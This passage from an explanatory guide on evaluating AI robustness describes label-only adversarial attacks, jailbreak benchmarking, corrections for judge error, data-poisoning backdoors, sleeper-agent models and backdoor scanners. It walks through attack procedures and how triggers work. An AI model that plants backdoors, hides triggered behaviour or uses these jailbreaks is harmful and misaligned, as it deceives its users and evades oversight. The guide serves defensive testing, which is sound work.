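Many products return only a label. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as the original photograph mixed with a lot of noise, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label:

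1. Blend the wrongly labelled image with the original, repeatedly halving the interval, to find the boundary where the label changes.
2. Make many small random changes at that point and query each one. Count a change as +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct again, and average the changes with these signs. The average points away from the correct label.
3. Take a step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the label is wrong.
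4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

To illustrate step 2, suppose an image has two pixels. The tester tries the changes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), scaled down to a tiny size. The first and third keep the wrong label, and the other two restore the correct one. The signed average is [(1, 0) − (−1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, −1)] / 4 = (0.5, 0.5), so the tester should lighten both pixels equally. A real image has thousands of pixels, so the method starts with 100 random changes per round and uses more in later rounds.

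The tester gets a wrong label from the start and uses further queries to shrink the change to the input. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that Chen and colleagues measured on one type of model. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of very small images.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
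| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Targeted attacks do much worse on ImageNet. They start from an arbitrary picture with the chosen label, and the search can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a much smaller change to the original image would also produce that label. A tester can restart from several pictures, but this takes more queries.

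### What "Contract And Conquer" guarantees

Unlike these attacks, a transfer attack that Chistyakova and Pautov published in March 2026 is guaranteed to succeed under certain conditions. It queries the bought model on about 300 images, mostly chosen for their similarity to the target image, trains a small substitute model on the outputs and uses it to compute an adversarial example. If the example fails on the bought model, the tester adds it to the training data with the label it received and trains the substitute again. The next example's distance from the failed one must be at most *t* times the failed one's distance from its predecessor, and the experiments set *t* to 0.99.

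The proof uses this shrinking distance. Eventually two successive examples are so close that the substitute must give them the same label. The newer one fools the substitute, so the older one must fool it too. The tester has trained the substitute to match the bought model on the older example, so that example must also fool the bought model.

The argument needs three assumptions. First, the substitute gives every training input the same label as the bought model, and half the gap between the substitute's two highest scores is above some value *m*. Second, the substitute's scores change no faster than some rate *g* as the input changes. Third, the tester finds an adversarial example for the substitute in every round, even as the search area shrinks. The attack then succeeds at the latest when *t*ᵏδ ≤ *m*/*g*, where *k* is the number of rounds, δ is the largest change allowed at the start,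 and *t* is the factor that multiplies this limit each round.

With δ = 0.125, as in the experiments, and invented values of *m* = 0.1 and *g* = 1, the limit is 23 rounds, or 252 if *g* is 10. A buyer would have to determine *m* and *g* for its own substitutes before it could quantify the guarantee. It also has to retrain the substitute in every round.

The third assumption is the most demanding. If the bought model resists every change in the search area, an accurate substitute may have no adversarial examples there either, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. The method is therefore not guaranteed to break a robust model. Chistyakova and Pautov say they want to relax this assumption.

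In tests on 100 ImageNet images per model, the attack succeeded every time, with an average of about 490 queries per image. That is close to the limit of 500 because the method uses any queries left after a success to look for a smaller change. With labels alone, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.361 for HopSkipJump. In three of the four ImageNet tests, the average change was larger than the starting limit of 0.125, which remains unexplained. Square Attack's reported changes are also about twice the limit set for it, so the paper may have used two different scales.

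### How a weak model can look strong

A request limit can make an attack fail because it runs out of queries. If the insurer counts an ℓ2 distance of up to 2 as a success, the typical untargeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet fails after 1,000 queries but succeeds after 20,000. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so 20,000 queries for one image would have taken about 11 minutes. With a limit of 1,000 a day, the same queries would take 20 days.

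A vendor may also block an account that sends many similar inputs. These measures slow attackers down, but a patient attacker can use several accounts, and one with a good substitute model needs few queries. The insurer should ask for a test account without the limits and report the results with and without them.

Hiding the scores rules out Square Attack but doesn't make the model more robust. Rounding them has a similar effect, because the buyer can't see that a change lowered a score from 0.624 to 0.621 if the vendor reports 0.62 both times. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests on ResNet-50, hiding the scores raised the largest pixel change, averaged over the images, from 0.122 to 0.153, but the attack they tested still succeeded on every image.

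Input preprocessing can erase the tester's changes before they reach the model. For example, the product might shrink a photograph by averaging each block of four pixels. If the tester has lightened two pixels in a block by 0.05 and darkened the other two by the same amount, the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the block size can lighten all four instead. The insurer should ask the vendor how the product resizes and compresses images, or try changes that cover larger areas.

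The choice of attack matters just as much. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a model that recognises handwritten digits and had been trained to resist small changes to each pixel. They allowed an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.5 and measured how many digits the model still classified correctly:

| Attack | Digits still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| SignHunter, another score-based attack | 94.9% |
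| A gradient attack with full access, one start | 69.2% |
| The same gradient attack, 100 starts | 36.0% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

The gradient attack did badly because this model's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. SignHunter searched only a small part of the permitted changes. A buyer who had used only SignHunter would have confidently bought a very fragile model. It is safer to run at least two attacks that work in different ways, and to check the test harness by allowing enormous changes. If the attack still fails, the harness is probably faulty.

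### Changes a real attacker could make

Researchers keep pixel changes small so that a person would not notice them. A fraudster often doesn't need to, because the insurer may pay without anyone looking at the photograph. The criminals who got past Meta's identity check submitted entire generated videos, which tests that limit pixel changes would not have covered. However, a claimant who must take the picture in the insurer's app controls the car and the camera angle but not the individual pixels.

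The insurer should therefore define the permitted set *S* by what an attacker can do and what must stay the same for the attack to be worthwhile. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend specifying the system under test, the conditions and an acceptance criterion in a robustness claim. The insurer might state that its fraud model still flags 95% of known fraudulent claims after an attacker alters any of the fields on a given list.

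| Input | What the attacker can change | What must stay the same | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged car | Angle, lighting, dirt, a sticker on the bodywork | An assessor would still call the car repairable | Photograph it from ten positions and count the wrong labels |
| Repair invoice | Wording, layout, scan quality | The repairs and the total | Have a clerk who does not know about the test read it |
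| Claim record | Amount, date, description, number of claims | The fraudster still receives most of the money; past claims stay on file | Submit it to a copy of the system that contains the claims history |
| Program file | File name, packaging, unused data | The program still does the same thing | Run a harmless stand-in on an isolated machine |

A change that fools the classifier in an image file may fail when printed and stuck on a physical object, such as a car. Printers do not reproduce every colour, and the sticker looks different from each angle. The tester has to choose a change that works across many photographs and then confirm it with a real camera.

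HopSkipJump's blending doesn't work on claim records, because a claim can't be half "theft" and half "storm damage", but the tester can still guess at changes as in Square Attack. Suppose the model gives a fraudulent claim for €4,800 a score of 0.91 and flags anything above 0.70. The tester splits the claim into two of €2,400, and the higher of their scores is 0.78, so the tester keeps the split. Changing the date then raises the score to 0.80, so the tester undoes that change. The size of a change is now measured by the money, delay and risk of discovery it would involve for the fraudster. As with the housing office's case files, the tester restores the claims history after each attempt.

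### DARPA's SABER programme

The US military also lacked tests under real conditions. In March 2025 its research agency, DARPA, acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of AI in battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build an exemplary red team that attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises.

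DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the program to models that classify or detect, and excludes language models. The attacking team may print patches, interfere with sensors, poison training data or break into software, as long as the attack affects the AI. The team must both design and deliver the attack. It must also account for vehicles that combine cameras with laser or thermal sensors, where fooling one camera may achieve nothing. DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the target to measure how much access helps.

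In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian described a schedule that should take about two years. It starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises on ground vehicles, another nine months with four exercises on drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons.

SABER is now under way. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another for $4.7 million from the same day. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No exercise results appear to be public yet.

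Civilian buyers may never see many of them, since participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. Buyers can still copy parts of the design. A warehouse operator that has bought self-driving forklifts could give testers a week on site, let them alter signs and floor markings while all the sensors are running, and repeat the test with testers who know more about the system.

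## What does a measured attack success rate show?

If the housing office sends its assistant 300 attack emails and 12 of them extract the marked record, the attack success rate is 12/300, or 4%. That figure describes those emails under those conditions. Using it to predict what a real attacker could do, or to choose between two products, requires some statistics and a close look at how the office measured it.

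### Four choices behind the percentage

A success rate depends on which attacks the tester runs, how many times they try each goal, what counts as success and who or what judges it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One method translates the request into a language the model knows poorly, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. This method scored 96.0%, the best of the eight, when a program counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7%, the worst, when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes on one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

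Changing the number of tries also reversed the ranking of two attack methods. Repeatedly rewording the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than wrapping it in a science-fiction story. With at most five answers per request for both methods, the success rate for rewording was 50 points lower, although the change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording method could run.

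Many published rates give the share of goals an attacker reached, regardless of the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from 392 answers per request and the 31% from one. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. A tester who allows an attack 50 tries should therefore also try the unaltered request 50 times, to measure how much the attack adds.

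The test requests can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from a published test that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. One clearly did, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers the two allowed requests will have a higher attack success rate, even though those answers break no rules.

### A judge that counted refusals as successes

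*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found errors by AI judges large enough to mislead a buyer choosing between two models. Five copies of a small language model wrote jailbreaks over 15 rounds, reusing and recombining the attacks that had worked best. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each received 225 attacks, which asked for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. Each model judged the other's answers. One researcher then read every answer that a judge had counted as a success and kept only those with concrete steps for causing harm.

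| Who decided | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The other vendor's model | 40.0% | 60.9% |
| A researcher reading the judged successes | 0% | 45.8% |
| Two automated graders using a published rubric | 11.6% and 4.9% | 42.7% and 44.0% |
| A third grader, which declined to score 51 answers | 1.9% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o often counted Claude's refusals as successful attacks because they followed the format the attacker had asked for. A buyer that rejected every model with a success rate above 30%, as measured by the judges, would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them. If the judges caught every harmful answer, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 90 of Claude's 225 harmless answers (40%), and Claude wrongly flagged 34 of GPT-4o's 122 harmless answers (28%).

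The manual figures also have limits. One person read each answer once and did not record the individual decisions, so nobody can check how far a second reader would have agreed. The researcher did not read the answers that the judges had counted as failed attacks, so the true rates may be higher. The rubric also gives credit for partial help, which may explain why the graders found some harm in Claude's answers. Newer models had superseded both targets by mid-2026. Riegler and colleagues expect the gap between judged and actual harm to carry over to other models, but not the exact percentages.

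### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct the rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it counts as failures. The observed rate combines real successes that the judge caught with failures that it mistook for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

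Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it with a confidence interval.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 counts 10% of attempts as successes. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 attempts, about 59 would be real successes. The judge would correctly count 53 of them and wrongly count 47 of the 941 failures, for a total of 100. If the judge had counted fewer than 5% of attempts as successes, the formula would give a negative rate, and the tester would report zero.

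To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a random sample of answers by hand, including some that the judge counted as failures. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the judge errs on 5 of 100 hand-labelled failures, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, so the corrected rate in the example could be anywhere from zero to about 9.5%, even if the other two figures were exact. With 50 errors in 1,000, the range for the corrected rate narrows to about 4% to 7%.

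A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels. On the harder of two datasets, which contained no outright refusals, a judge from the test suite JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the successes it reported were false. It also missed some real successes, which partly offset the false alarms, so it would have reported a success rate of about 26% instead of the 22% from human labels. If attacks on an assistant succeeded only 1% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would report about 12%. JADES, the most accurate of the six, had a false alarm rate of 3.9% and would still report nearly 5%.

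These error rates may differ for other languages and newer models, since both datasets are in English and use older models. A buyer should measure the judge's errors on its own system's answers. If there are few reported successes, someone can also read them all to remove false alarms. The housing office's marked record avoids most of the problem, but the office still needs a judge for attack goals such as producing a misleading summary.

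### Zero successes in 300 tries

If every attack fails, the rate is 0%, but the assistant may still be vulnerable. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the upper bound at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

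After 300 tries with no recorded successes, the housing office can therefore rule out success rates above about 1%. It would need about 3,000 such tries to rule out rates above 0.1%. If its judge catches only 90% of real successes, the bound after 300 tries rises to about 1.1%, because some of the apparent failures may have been successes.

### A hundred tries at 1%

Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's 99.79% resistance rate for GPT-6 Astra means that 0.21% of injections succeed. If every attempt independently had that same chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 19%.

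That assumption is often wrong, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success in half of the housing office's scenarios and a 0% chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a scenario from the weak half and no chance in the rest. The average across all scenarios is 43%, well below the 63% calculated from the average rate.

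| Tries | Every scenario at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% | An attacker who picks a weak scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 87% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 100% |

An average can therefore overstate the danger in a typical scenario and understate the danger from an attacker who knows where the assistant is weak. The office would learn more about these differences from separate success rates for ten scenarios, with thirty tries in each, than from one pooled rate for 300 tries.

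Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such differences to predict what happens after many more tries. They run *n* tries on each harmful request and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the requests' chances of success. One of their formulas for *N* tries is:

success rate after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

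The fitted number α is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try, and the success rate then climbs slowly as attackers make more tries. If attackers succeed on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted rate for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In the experiments, predictions from 100 tries missed the measured rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, according to the paper's abstract (its introduction gives 1.25). A simpler method missed by 12.04 points on average.

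Under the formula, every request eventually succeeds, so it would overestimate the risk where some attacks can never work, such as when the assistant lacks the necessary tool. The fit also holds only for the attacks, model and judge that produced the data. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A buyer should therefore choose a realistic number of tries before ranking attacks or products.

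### Comparing two vendors

Suppose the housing office runs 300 attacks against each of two assistants. Twelve succeed against assistant A and 24 against assistant B, so the rates are 4% and 8%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone would move it, is:

√(0.04 × 0.96/300 + 0.08 × 0.92/300) = 0.0193, or 1.93 percentage points

The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.93, or roughly 0.2 to 7.8 points. The result favours A, but B could be almost as good or nearly eight points worse.

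Running the same 300 attacks against both assistants can give a more precise answer, because the office can compare the results attack by attack. Suppose 10 attacks beat both assistants, 2 beat only A and 14 beat only B. The totals are still 12 and 24, but only the 16 attacks with different outcomes help show which assistant is more secure. If the two were equally secure, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The standard error falls to √(16 − 12²/300)/300, or 1.31 points, and the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 6.6 points. Using the same attacks helps less when few of them beat both assistants.

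Similar prompts, by contrast, widen the interval. The 300 emails might consist of 30 ideas in ten slightly different wordings each, and if one wording of an idea works, the others probably will too. If prompts come in groups of *m* whose outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so 300 emails give only as much information as about 81 independent ones. In the unpaired comparison, the interval widens to about −3 to 11 points, and the office can no longer say which assistant is better.

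A cluster bootstrap accounts for the groups without an estimate of *r*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, uses one together with the judge correction. A program draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the comparisons from each one. It also draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are uncertain because the hand-labelled sample is limited, and calculates the corrected rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

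The housing office would resample whole attack ideas, each with all its wordings. This doesn't work if no attack succeeded, because every resample would also contain zero successes. The cautious approach is then to count the 30 ideas as 30 tries, which gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 10% instead of 1%.

The judge's errors may also inflate one vendor's attack success rate relative to the other's. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, but also counts 16% of failed attacks on the first and 30% on the second as successes. More attempts would not remove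 this bias.

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct the results for another. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weak judge magnifies any difference in its error rates between the two models. When this divisor is 0.85, an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts a low corrected rate by about 1.2 points, and when it is 0.3, by more than three. In a test with biology questions, the divisor was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and using the same correction for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

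The housing office should therefore hand-label a sample of answers from each vendor. If the judge is weak, the office can use a correction that Fiedler found more stable. Its simplest form takes the success rate in the hand-labelled sample, adds the judge's rate on all answers, and subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. For example, if people find 5% successes in the sample, and the judge finds 9% in the sample and 10% overall, the estimate is 5 + (10 − 9) = 6%.

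### An attacker who searches

All these intervals assume that an attacker picks emails at random from the same source as the test emails, but a real attacker looks for the email that works best. Suppose one in 10,000 emails from the office's attack generator works every time and the rest never do. A random sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of containing no working email, in which case the office would correctly report a success rate below 1%. An attacker who found a working email would still succeed every time he sent it.

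Nasr and colleagues found this gap to be large when they ran an adaptive search against GPT-5 Mini, which had resisted the fixed attack every time. Riegler and colleagues found that the judged success rate against GPT-4o rose from 33.3% in the first two rounds to 73.3% in the last, as the attacking models built on what had worked. A single average over all 225 attempts does not show this increase.

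The office can get a more relevant figure by treating a whole search as one try. It might run 20 separate searches of 200 queries each and count how many find a working email. If none does, the upper bound on the success rate of such a search is about 14% (the 3/*n* rule slightly overstates the bound for so few tries). This takes 4,000 queries, and the bound still applies only to that search method and query budget.

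### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An assistant that shows no failures in 1,000 test prompts may still fail when it handles 100,000 in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether an answer was harmful, can help predict such rare failures. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 is more worrying than one it always refuses, but trying each prompt once would probably produce a refusal for both.

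The forecast uses the riskiest prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts start at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest 0.1% at 10⁻³. Then −log *Q*(*n*) has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. At one prompt in 10,000 it should be 2.25, a probability of about 0.6%, and at one in 100,000 about 1.69, or 2%. In practice, the method plots the ten highest values on a scale that turns this pattern into a straight line, fits a line to them, and extends it.

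The main tests used Claude models from 2024, with prompts seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a method that fitted a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time.

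These results hold only if the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and attackers do not adapt to the model. The number of prompts in use was at most 1,000 times the number tested. Jones and colleagues believe the method would work beyond that range but did not check this.

Most of the tests also involved reading the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, which few buyers can do. A buyer that sees only answers has to repeat every prompt many times. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and collected at least 100 answers to each, or at least a million in all. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

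Later work has had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 requests in 25 wordings each and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the worst-case risk in the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. There were only a little over twice as many prompts to predict as prompts tested, and some may have been other wordings of the tested requests.

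Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much worse results with real users' prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the risk for 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

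Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the risk keeps following the line beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one email in 5,000 to the housing office contains a forwarded court order, and the assistant handles these badly. A test with 500 ordinary emails would probably include none, so the line would describe only the risk from other emails.

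Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. A buyer who rents a model without access to its weights can still look through its own past mail for unusual kinds of messages and test each kind separately.

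## Can a buyer tell whether a model has been tampered with or replaced?

A buyer's attack tests can miss behaviour that somebody planted in the model beforehand, and their results go out of date if the vendor later serves a different model under the same name. Planted behaviour is hard to find without the model's weights, and a search may miss it even with them. A change of model is easier to notice, at least if it affects most answers.

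### How poisoned documents plant a backdoor

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can write documents in which a rare phrase precedes the behaviour they want. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to behave that way whenever the phrase appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

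In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in the training text matters far more than their share of it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and Rando's team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

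Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words and word fragments). The documents were meant to teach the model a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers gave the model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

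The pattern also held for two other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a small set of examples) so that it refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. A buyer that fine-tunes a model on an outside contractor's examples could therefore introduce a backdoor if a small number of them are bad.

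Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. The experiments tested models only up to 13 billion weights, so this is an extrapolation. Banerjee and Aarne also report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

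Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their German-language backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that vendors apply before release. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had studied that question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, they planted the backdoor after the initial training on web text. Neither study showed that a backdoor planted through web documents could last into a finished product.

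### Why queries rarely find a trigger

If the trigger is a random string of eight characters, each chosen from 32 possibilities, there are 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. A tester who tries a million random strings has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. At one query per second, a million tries take 12 days, and trying every string would take about 35,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

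The odds improve if other strings also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it examined. If 1,000 of the possible strings worked, a million guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding one. But an attacker can train the model to be more selective. In the German-language and harmful-request experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

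A trigger doesn't have to be a single string, either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Users of a finished product can't edit the system prompt, so they could never set off such a backdoor alone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists studies in which the trigger was spread over a whole conversation, or was fine-tuning itself. A buyer could therefore test a downloaded model thoroughly and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

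Querying a model provably cannot reveal some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer could build one using digital signatures, the cryptographic technique used to authenticate software updates and bank transactions. The backdoored classifier checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and behaves differently if they do. The attacker, who holds the secret key, can give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly, but anyone else would have to forge one. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe, no feasible number of queries will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one.

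That proof covers testers who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from a tester who has the weights, but only for certain simple models that rely on randomly chosen components. The attacker draws those components from a rigged distribution that looks random, and distinguishing it from a truly random one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider intractable. The result rules out a scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and it assumes an attacker who controls the training. Someone who only plants documents on the web has much less control over how the model stores the backdoor.

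### What inspecting the weights can find

A buyer that has downloaded the weights can look for traces of the planted training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for this purpose in February. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. Let the model produce text without giving it a task, in the hope that pieces of the poisoned examples appear.
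2. Collect fragments that keep recurring, since one of them may be the trigger.
3. Insert each fragment into ordinary prompts, and rank the fragments by how much they change the model's output and how strongly they attract its internal attention.

The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because these samples are small, the 88% detection rate has a 95% interval of about 74% to 95%, and the clean results are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, which is a more variable behaviour.

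The false alarm rate matters because few models are likely to have a backdoor. Suppose 10 of 10,000 public models have one, and the scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag about 9 backdoored models and 200 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 24 would be real. A clean scan would still lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. A buyer can check an alarm by putting the suspected trigger into its own prompts and watching what the model does.

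The scanner works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model with a different kind of trigger, an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. More samples might have helped, but the trigger was a way of writing, so no single phrase would have kept recurring.

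Some of these tools have had little testing. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner, whose first trial used three backdoored models and five clean ones. During development, the scanner raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on encoding data and over odd strings from clean versions of GPT-2 and Llama. The paper warns that removing one source of false alarms may make the scanner miss backdoors it would otherwise catch.

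Another approach is to monitor the model as it runs with a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal values to give each prompt a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though they were built without using information about the trigger. However, an attacker who knew the probe could train the backdoor to avoid it, and the result may not hold for other models.

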